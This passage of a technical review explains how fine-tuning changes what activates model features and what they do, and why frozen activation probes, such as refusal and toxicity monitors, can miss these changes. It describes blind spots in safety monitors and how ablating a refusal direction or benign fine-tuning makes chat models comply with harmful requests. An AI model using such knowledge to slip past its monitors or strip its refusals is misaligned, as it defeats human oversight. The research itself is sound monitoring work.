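# Features that keep their effect while their triggers change, and what activation monitors miss

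## What activates a feature and what it does downstream

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a *logit*, for every token that might come next. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate vectors. Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. Examples include whether a statement is true, whether a review is positive, and whether a question asks about a country that doesn't exist. A safety team can therefore monitor one direction and raise an alarm when an input's vector lies far along it.

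An activation monitor relies on a feature's direction keeping the meaning it had when the team built the monitor. But developers keep training their models, and further training can change which inputs activate the direction, what the direction does to the model's output, or both. Measuring one of these is not enough to determine the other.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

An *activation* is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running monitors on live models, defines this stream as the running sum to which every attention and feed-forward block writes. Attention blocks move information between token positions, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Each block reads the sum so far and adds its result, so an earlier block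 affects a later one only through this sum.

A *feature* is a direction in activation space that represents something and can be present to varying degrees. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because individual neurons often respond in unrelated contexts. One hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes, is that models represent more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Models don't come with a list of these directions, so researchers have to find them.

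Developers can use labelled examples to train a *linear probe*, which has a weight vector w and a threshold τ and flags any input whose activation h satisfies w·h > τ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes linear and more complex probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Probes are appealing because the model computes h anyway, so monitoring adds only the cost of running a small classifier. Checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the total cost.

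Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can stay at 1 even if every score shifts to the same side of the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar pattern after benign model updates, where false-alarm rates shifted but AUROC changed little.

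A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild activations out of a few entries from a large dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a long list a of feature activations, nearly all of them zero because the function σ cuts off the weak ones. The decoder then adds up one direction per active feature, weighted by its activation, to approximate h. Each dictionary feature therefore has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector alone, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats it as the pair, in which the encoder vector reads the residual stream and determines whether the feature is on, and the decoder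 vector is what the feature writes. The equations don't require the two vectors to be parallel. Similarly, the input weights of an ordinary neuron in a feed-forward block determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.

*Steering* tests what a feature does downstream. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αd while the model runs, where d is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength, and looks at how the output changes.

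*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. It can change weights in many layers, so the activations that reach a given neuron may shift, and later layers may respond differently to the neuron's output. A *frozen* monitor is not updated to account for these changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), for example, trains probes only on the base model and then uses the same probes to score every updated version.

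### Three changes that fine-tuning can make

Write θ for the model's weights and a_f(x; θ) for the activation of feature f on input x. The *trigger set* of the feature is the set of inputs on which it is active above a stated threshold τ:

T_θ(f) = {x : a_f(x; θ) > τ}

For the other side, let L_θ(x, h) be the logits that the rest of the model computes when the activation at the chosen layer is h. The *downstream effect* is the difference that a push along the feature's direction makes:

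E_θ(f, x, α) = L_θ(x, h + αd) − L_θ(x, h)

A negative α that cancels the feature's current contribution removes the feature. The effect E depends on the input x because the later layers are nonlinear, so the same intervention can have different effects in two sentences. A claim that the effect stayed the same is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the set of inputs and the strength.

In *trigger drift*, fine-tuning changes T while E stays the same on matched inputs. The feature does its old job on new occasions.

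*Direction drift* is a change in the direction along which a model's activations encode a property. A probe trained before fine-tuning no longer detects the property, but a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would.

The same inputs can also keep activating the feature while later layers respond to it differently, in which case E changes and T does not.

Real fine-tuning may well mix all of these changes. They require different measurements, which matters when judging a study. Detecting trigger drift requires comparing the inputs that activate the feature before and after fine-tuning, and checking that its effect stayed the same. Direction drift shows up when a retrained probe succeeds where the old one fails. Detecting a changed effect requires repeating the intervention on the new model.

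### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation h has two coordinates. A neuron has input weights k = (1, 0) and fires when k·h exceeds 1; its output then makes the model refuse the request. The safety team's monitor is a probe w = (1, −1) with threshold 0, trained to tell two inputs, A and B, apart. Fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, which moves the activations of A and B, but it does not change the neuron's weights.

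| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position h | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 2) |
| k·h (neuron fires above 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| w·h (probe flags above 0) | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Before fine-tuning, input A activates the neuron and the probe flags A. After fine-tuning, input B activates the neuron and A does not, but the probe still flags A and not B. Its AUROC for separating A from B is 1 both times, yet after fine-tuning it gives the wrong answer for both inputs when used to predict which one the model will refuse.

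The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal the change because the probe subtracts the second coordinate, which the neuron ignores. B has moved 1.5 along k, enough to fire the neuron, but its value of 2 on the second coordinate outweighs that in the probe's score. The gap between the two probe scores has shrunk from 4 to 1, however, so a team that logged raw scores as well as accuracy might have suspected a change.

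A monitor that reads k itself catches B. But if it is graded against the old labels, with A positive and B negative, its AUROC falls from 1 to 0, so it appears to have failed even though it is the only monitor that still tracks the model's refusals. A monitor's blind spots therefore depend on which side it reads and how its builders validated it. Input labels test whether it recognises A, but only a comparison with the model's behaviour tests whether it predicts refusals. A team that runs the first test and assumes the monitor would pass the second leaves this gap in its validation.

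Direction drift occurs if fine-tuning instead moves A to (2, 3) and B to (0, 0.5). The neuron still fires only on A, but the old probe scores A at −1 and B at −0.5. It therefore misses A and ranks A below B, although a new probe along (1, 1) would separate them easily. The validation score collapses while the model continues to refuse the same input. The effect changes if A and B stay where they started but fine-tuning reverses the neuron's output weights, so that firing now makes the model comply. Both k·h and w·h are unchanged, so no monitor that reads these activations can detect the change.

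Neuroscientists who record the same cells for weeks face this problem too, and call it *representational drift*. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes it as systematic change in neural responses to fixed stimuli. They have had to ask how a brain area or an outside decoder can keep reading a signal whose code is changing. That question also applies to a frozen probe on a language model.

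### Reading and writing in an unchanged model

In the example, the probe and the neuron read different directions by construction. A similar gap exists in real models before any fine-tuning.

Arad and colleagues measured what activates individual SAE features and how those features affect the output. They drew 100 features at random from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens whose logits would rise most if its decoder direction went straight to the output. A feature's *input score* is the fraction of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. Its *output score* measures how much the rank-weighted probability of the best-placed token on the list rises when they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

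Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores are high in the first half of the layers, output scores are high in the last third, and both are low in between. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about 0.000005. Weak steering with it does nothing, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it makes the model mention hair in the story, in fluent sentences. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of listed tokens per steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

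The scores have limited meaning because each compares the feature with the same list of 20 tokens. The "hair" feature does have triggers, but they aren't the words it promotes. A middle-layer feature whose function isn't tied to particular words will score low on both, whatever it does. Some features score high on both, such as a "contact" feature that fills the text with "lenses" when steered.

Few of the features tested in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* had a consistent effect across contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They used three kinds of SAE after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some features had to do with stored facts, namely which country a city belongs to, and others were active across tasks defined in the prompt, such as copying a sequence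 or applying an invented rule. Of the fact features with enough data to judge, 25 out of 10,632 moved the logits in one consistent direction, as did 3 of the 239 candidates from the prompt-defined tasks.

Those task features still affect the model's performance. In a task where the model must look up a label for certain words, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine randomly chosen features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The task features' effects are probably scattered because a feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. Many fact features had more orderly effects, which were confined to a few dimensions in 14% to 36% of the judged cases, depending on the SAE. The study covers one layer of one small model, and 159 of the 239 task candidates fitted none of its categories,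 so these proportions may not generalize.

Even so, comparisons of a feature's effect before and after a change seem to need the same contexts in both measurements. If the effect varies with context, averaging it over whichever inputs activate the feature will mislead, because the average can change when those inputs change, even if the later layers stay the same.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) test how what a probe can decode differs from what the model uses. They applied a truth probe from earlier work to Gemma 2 9B Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual statements deceptively. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by how closely each decoder direction aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the gap between the "True"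 and "False" logits is to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

Next they removed features in sets of 16. Removing features high on both rankings flipped the model's answer on 12% of statements, compared with 6% for the features best aligned with the probe and under 1% for random features. Yet removing the best-aligned features moved the probe's score more than three times as far as removing those high on both rankings. A monitor's reading can therefore change a lot while the model's answer mostly stays the same.

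The result is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that alignment with the probe alone fails to pick out causes, in one model, at one layer and on one task. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction does affect what the model answers. Selecting features by both sensitivity and how strongly they fire flipped 17.6%, compared with 5.4% for sensitivity alone. When the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the contrast between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

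There is a statistical reason to expect some gap of this sort. The simplest direction for a concept is the *mean difference* Δμ, the average activation of positive examples minus the average of negative ones. The standard way to get a better detector is Fisher's discriminant, w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, which uses the within-class covariance Σ to correct for how examples vary within each class. It can subtract a coordinate that is uninformative about the concept to cancel noise in an informative one. The calculation doesn't take into account how later layers will respond to a push along w.

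Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in three instruction-tuned models, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, while the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

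A single vector can also both detect a behavior and control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a vector in Gemma 2 2B that detects whether the model is about to wrap its output in code-formatting marks. Adding this vector to the activations prevented the formatting on every query they tried. From layer 5 on, a probe also perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones, but the detection direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that produces a refusal (cosine 0.12).

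That cosine was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning, 0.1197 and 0.1200. The researchers built both directions from the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, so the match shows only that the angle between the relevant rows of this matrix barely changed. It does not show which inputs activated the directions in either model or how strongly the directions acted, so it is not evidence that fine-tuning leaves the two sides of a feature unchanged.

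Steering a feature strongly can change a model's behaviour even when the feature has little measurable effect at its natural values. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-examines a published SAE feature that activates on entities Gemma 2 2B does not know. Steering hard along it raised the rate at which the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at the entity's last token to a high value from its natural range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to a value beyond any observed on ordinary inputs raised the rate by 12 points. Copying natural values from prompts about unknown entities into matched prompts about known ones reproduced only 12% of the ordinary difference in behaviour, and the margin of error again included zero. Copying can detect a large effect where there is one, since it reproduced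 95% of the difference for a set of 147 features that handle subject–verb agreement in a much smaller model. A steering test that gives the same result before and after fine-tuning therefore shows that later layers still respond to a push of that size. A further experiment is needed to determine whether the fine-tuned model relies on the feature at the strengths it reaches on real inputs.

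## Toxicity neurons before and after preference training

Trigger drift is convenient to study in feed-forward neurons because each neuron has separate input and output weights, which researchers can compare before and after fine-tuning. Two studies have done this for neurons that promote toxic language. Both found that training barely changed the neurons' output vectors but did change how active the neurons are. The studies disagree about how much of the drop in toxicity these neurons explain, and neither tested whether new inputs now activate them.

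### Keys and values

A feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes the residual-stream vector x at one token position and adds this sum back to the stream:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a *key vector* kᵢ and a *value vector* vᵢ. The dot product x·kᵢ measures how well the input x matches the key. The function σ is applied to this product, mapping negative values to roughly zero, and gives the neuron's activation mᵢ. The neuron outputs vᵢ scaled by mᵢ, so its output has the same direction on every input and varies only in size.

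In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this interpretation on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, ran every sentence prefix in the training set through the model, and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's prefixes. One key in the first layer activates on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer activates on text about television shows.

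Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, which helps interpret the vector. A neuron's key and value match only loosely. In the upper layers, the value's top token was the actual next word after the key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of neurons, far above chance. In the lower layers, this almost never happened. As with the input and output features of sparse autoencoders, you can't tell what activates a neuron from what it outputs.

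Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use a gated version, in which mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x). Each neuron then has two reading vectors, kᵢ and wᵢ, but one writing vector.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training minimises

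−log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and gives most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly compared with the frozen copy. The loss comes from an objective that rewards preferred answers and penalises distance from the starting model, so the method favours small changes in behaviour. β sets the strength of the penalty.

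### The original finding in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream to distinguish toxic comments from others, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. They then selected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Several of these promote swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

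These vectors affect the output. Subtracting the vector closest to the probe from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that lead language models to produce extremely toxic text.

For DPO, the researchers built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 steered towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity on the 1,199 prompts fell to 0.208, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

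After preference training, the toxic neurons were less active, although the weights had hardly changed. Every parameter, including the key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. A cosine of 0.99 would still allow a change perpendicular to the original vector of about 14% of its length, but the average norm difference was below 10⁻⁵, which suggests that the changes were much smaller.

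Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the neurons' inputs. If training shifts the incoming vector from x to x + δ, its dot product with the neuron's key k becomes x·k + δ·k, and the neuron stops firing when δ·k is negative enough. At layer 19, the residual streams for the toxic prompts had moved in a consistent direction, out of the region where the most toxic neuron fires.

The shift δ comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. In the layers just before layer 19, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to δ. But most neurons in GPT-2 are inactive on any given input, and its version of σ gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of these changes so that they push toward δ. Suppose an inactive neuron has activation −0.1 and training moves its value vector by −0.001 along some direction. The neuron now adds an extra 0.0001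 along that direction, and 50,000 such neurons together add 5. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widely spread because training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would also have kept individual changes small.

Two features of the design weaken the evidence a little. The researchers used the same toxicity probe to select the 128 neurons and to steer the rejected continuations, so DPO trained against the direction that defined the neurons. They also averaged activations over 20 tokens that each model generated itself, so the two models may be processing different text after the first new token. A neuron that responds to swearing will activate less in a model that has stopped swearing. The layer-19 comparison pairs the two models' residual streams prompt by prompt, so the difference in text is less likely to explain the whole drop.

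### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons could become less active after DPO without this being the main reason that the model's output improves. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised June 2025) on GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They trained each model with DPO on Lee's pairs, then returned to the original model and set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, a form of *activation patching*. If the drop in toxicity comes mainly from the toxic neurons, patching them should reproduce most of it.

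Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe reproduced only 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Counting more neurons as toxic doesn't explain the reduction either. In Llama, about 61,000 neurons point towards toxicity, had positive activations before training and contributed less to toxicity after it. Patching all of them lowered the toxicity score only from 0.496 to 0.488.

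The rest of the reduction comes from neurons throughout the network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the component of its value vector along the probe. That contribution falls if the value vector points towards toxicity and the activation decreases, or if the vector points away from toxicity and the activation increases. In either case the activation may start out positive or negative, which gives four groups of neurons. Yang and colleagues patched one group at a time, keeping the earlier patches, until all four were in place.

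| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Original with all four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

(These scores come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.)

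Patching all four groups reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Gemma and Llama, it achieves about 94% and 85% of DPO's reduction. An appendix table gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but patching beats DPO in Mistral with either figure.

The choice of neurons makes it less surprising that patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO, the training it imitates. The four patched groups contain all the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO and no others. The patch leaves unchanged the 42% to 48% of neurons that wrote more. Because the groups are defined by outcome, they needn't correspond to four mechanisms. Yang and colleagues also found that each group's activations shift according to its orientation towards the probe, which follows almost entirely from how the groups are defined, given that the value vectors stayed put. Patching also reduced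 the overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text in all four models, for example from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2, while DPO barely changed it.

Setting a neuron's activation to an average also removes its response to individual inputs, which might lower toxicity by itself. But when Yang and colleagues patched the neurons that contributed more to toxicity after DPO, toxicity rose in all four models. This partly addresses the concern, because it shows that fixing activations doesn't automatically reduce toxicity. A method from *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) would avoid the problem because it copies the tuned model's activations anew for each generated token.

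These results are consistent with the offset that Lee and colleagues described, but they show that it acts on far more than the toxic neurons. At least in Llama and Gemma, a monitor that read only those neurons would have missed most of what DPO did.

### Later work on smaller models

The follow-ups on toxicity from 2025 and 2026 use models smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with their own method on two sizes of GPT-2 and on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. On a sample toxic text, DPO's changes to the activations were small and spread over many tokens and layers, which fits the earlier findings.

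Across all their toxic prompts, however, the change was largest in the neurons that point most strongly towards or away from toxicity and smallest in the neutral ones. Yang and colleagues had found practically no correlation between a neuron's activation shift and its alignment with the probe, and called the shifts largely random. The two results are compatible because a linear correlation can miss a U-shaped pattern, and strongly aligned neurons may shift more than others with almost as many shifting up as down.

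Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, measured how well probes detect toxicity after preference training. In Gemma-3-1B, DPO with labels from an ordinary text classifier cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%. On the updated model, toxicity probes trained before DPO had an AUROC of 0.866, while newly trained probes had only 0.770. If DPO had only changed the direction that represents toxicity, the new probes should have done better than the old ones. Toxicity may have become harder to read from the activations along any single direction, but this was one noisy run with few toxic replies left to detect.

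### Whether new inputs activate the neurons

Lee's and Yang's teams both measured activations on the same 1,199 toxic prompts. After DPO, the toxic neurons write nearly the same vectors as before, and on average the old prompts activate them less. That their downstream effect stayed the same is partly an inference, since it also depends on how later layers respond. Lee and colleagues could restore the tuned model's toxicity to its original level, so the capability survives DPO. But trigger drift also requires inputs that activate a toxic neuron after DPO and did not before, and neither team looked for these.

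The offset account limits what such a search could find. Suppose DPO adds the same δ to every input, and ignore the rescaling that the model applies before each block. A toxic neuron with δ·k = −0.5 then needs a match 0.5 higher than before to reach the same activation, so it loses triggers and gains none. A neuron with positive δ·k keeps all its triggers and may gain some. Replacing an old trigger with a new one at the same threshold would therefore require a shift that varies with the input.

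*MetaSteer* (2026) gives some reason to expect a nearly uniform shift. It considers a single choice between a preferred and a rejected next token. The gradient of the gap between their log-probabilities, with respect to the final activation, always points along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. To a first approximation, then, DPO adds a fixed direction to the activations. But this argument covers only one pair of tokens and the last layer, and real training data contain many pairs. Lee's plot of consistent shifts covers only prompts that elicit toxic text, so it doesn't show how the residual stream moves on a medical question or a piece of fiction.

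Yang's results are consistent with some neurons having gained new triggers. Some neurons contributed more to toxicity after DPO, so toxic-aligned neurons must have become more active, neurons pointing away from toxicity must have become less active, or both. The results are averages over 1,199 prompts, so they don't show which inputs caused these changes.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can change what neurons write. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on answers about a favourite animal. The training rotated the value vectors of late-layer neurons towards the first fragment of the animal's name, with larger rotations for neurons that were more active in the training context. The models then promoted the name everywhere, even inside lists of numbers. Lee's and Yang's teams found that value vectors stayed stable under DPO on toxicity, so researchers would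 have to check whether this holds for other training.

Comparing weights can't show whether a neuron has new triggers, however, because a neuron with unchanged weights can still get new triggers if earlier layers send it different inputs. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with hallucination, measures how far each neuron's reading and writing weights turn between a base model and its chat version. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity. For Lee's toxic neurons it would be below 0.01 for both sets of weights, even though their activations fell. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) also compares weights. It decodes one of each neuron's reading vectors in Llama 3.1 8B into its most probable token, and finds the same token after instruction tuning in 75.4% of cases.

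The procedure Geva and colleagues used in 2020 would supply the missing measurement. A researcher would run a large, varied collection of text through the model before and after DPO, and list the passages that activate each toxic neuron above a fixed threshold. Because both models would read the same text, differences in what they generate couldn't distort the comparison. For any passage that appears only on the second list, the researcher would then add the neuron's value vector to both models at the same strength and in the same contexts. If the logits changed by the same amount in both models, the result would count as trigger drift.

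## Refusal features as fine-tuning adds and weakens refusal

Preference training mostly made the toxic neurons less active on the prompts that Lee's and Yang's teams used. Fine-tuning can either add or weaken refusal. A *base model* has only learned to continue text and does not usually decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune it into a *chat model* that declines them. Customers may then fine-tune the chat model on their own data, and it can start complying again even if nothing in that data is harmful. If some feature produces the refusals, chat training should add harmful requests to its trigger set, and the customer's training should remove some of them.

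### The refusal direction

Most work on this question uses a direction from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. To find it, a researcher runs a set H of harmful instructions and a set B of harmless ones through a chat model, records the activation h(x) at one layer and one token near the end of each prompt, and subtracts the averages:

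r = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} h(x)

This is the mean difference Δμ again, with harmful prompts as the positive examples. Nothing in the formula refers to refusal. The direction earns its name from two interventions. *Directional ablation* deletes the component of every activation along r, at all layers and tokens. With r̂ for the unit vector along r, it replaces h with

h − (r̂·h) r̂

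Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then often complied. Steering with r itself, called *activation addition*, made the models refuse harmless instructions. Different layers and tokens give different candidates for r, so researchers try many and keep one that passes both tests.

The formula for r uses only the activations that the inputs produce, so recomputing r after fine-tuning shows how those activations are now arranged, but not whether the old direction still works. The interventions test what later layers do with the direction.

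A single refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them increased refusals by a similar amount, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. So steering along a direction may cause refusals even if the model doesn't rely on that direction for a given request. Likewise, a direction recomputed after fine-tuning could differ from the original even if both still cause refusals.

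### Which features respond to harm before and after chat training

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) proposed that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, rather than creating new ones. They trained SAEs at three depths in six base models (two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), then applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Each SAE has 65,536 features and keeps the 100 strongest at every token. The SAEs reconstruct the chat models' activations only moderately worse than the base models', so the same features can describe both.

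Both models in each pair then read the same 10 million tokens of ordinary pre-training text. The researchers kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of them depending on depth, and computed two ratios. The *explained ratio* compares two squared distances:

ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

If it is below 1, the reconstruction from base-model features is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The *intersection ratio* compares the sets of features active at the same token in the two models:

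IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, and the intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If two models each have 100 active features, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means about 67.

The toxicity studies had no measure like the intersection ratio. Here both models read identical text, so a feature that is active on a token in only one model has gained or lost that token as a trigger. But the size of the ratio is hard to interpret. Galichin and colleagues kept only the tokens where the activations had diverged, which made some turnover almost certain. The SAE's cut-off is also relative, so a feature can drop out of the top 100 because another feature became stronger, even if its own score stayed the same. The study has no baseline for comparison; a useful one would be the turnover that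 random noise of the same size causes in a base model.

The explained ratio has a different weakness, because a value below 1 doesn't rule out new features. At 0.7, the reconstruction error is still 70% as large as the distance between the two models. If chat training had created a feature missing from the base dictionary, its contribution could be part of that error.

For refusal, the researchers ranked SAE features at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B by difference of means, which is a feature's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. They ranked the base and chat models separately, and only 5 features appeared in both top 64s. Two random lists of that length would share 0.06 features on average, so the two models' responses to harmful text are related, but most of the chat model's top features are not among the base model's.

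To test causation, they combined the decoder vectors from each list into the best available approximation of the refusal direction. Removing the chat-list approximation cut the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base-list approximation cut it to about 70%.

Both versions of this test ran in the chat model. Nobody steered the base model along the same decoder vectors to see whether it would start refusing requests. The results therefore fit two explanations. Chat training may have given old features new triggers and left their effects unchanged, as in the drift account, or it may have connected those features to refusal for the first time, which would mean their downstream effects changed too.

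The two models were also doing different things at the tokens where Galichin and colleagues read them. A chat model receives each request inside a *chat template*, fixed text around the request whose final tokens end the user's turn and open the assistant's. The researchers read the chat model at the template's last token, where it is about to produce the first word of its answer. The base model has no template, so they read it at a line break after the instruction, where the text might continue in many ways. Some of the difference between the two lists could come from position and formatting rather than training. Running both models in both formats would have separated these causes.

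The overlap of 5 shows that the ranking changed a lot, but it doesn't establish that the chat model's refusal features were inactive on harmful requests before chat training. A feature can miss the base model's top 64 and still respond to harmful requests there, only less than others do. The researchers also didn't report what those features responded to in the base model, which a complete account of trigger drift would need.

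### One request read at two tokens

Further fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, raised the success rate of harmful requests to 75.4% in a Llama 3 chat model. A refusal rate can't be used to tell whether the model's activations have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguish them but don't lead to a refusal.

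*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work in which Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at a token after it, and showed that the two act separately. A model could thus represent a request as harmful at one token but fail to carry that representation over to the next few tokens. For a monitor, a trigger set is therefore incomplete without a token position, because the same request can exceed a probe's threshold at one token and fall below it at another.

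Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, read both positions in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five harmless datasets: Alpaca, two other collections of instructions, a set of maths problems and a set of medical questions. They made 120 of the versions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the other 18 by training every weight. They say a fine-tune *weakened refusal* if it raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with by at least 10 percentage points, as 84 of the 138 did. Alpaca weakened refusal in every chat model of the main grid, while the maths problems weakened it in only one.

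For each layer of each original chat model, they trained one probe at the last token of the request and another at the last token of the chat template. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions, using 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests that had played no part in fitting. Because AUROC started out near 1, they also measured how far apart the two groups' scores were:

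d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

*Retention* is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original. A retention of 1 means the old probe separates the groups as well in the fine-tuned model as in the original. The retention reported for each fine-tuned model is the median over the layers from halfway up the network to just before the end.

The probe's results hardly changed at the request's last token. AUROC was at least 0.9987 and retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tunes, including a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Where refusal weakened, the activations moved by a median of about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but this barely affected the probe.

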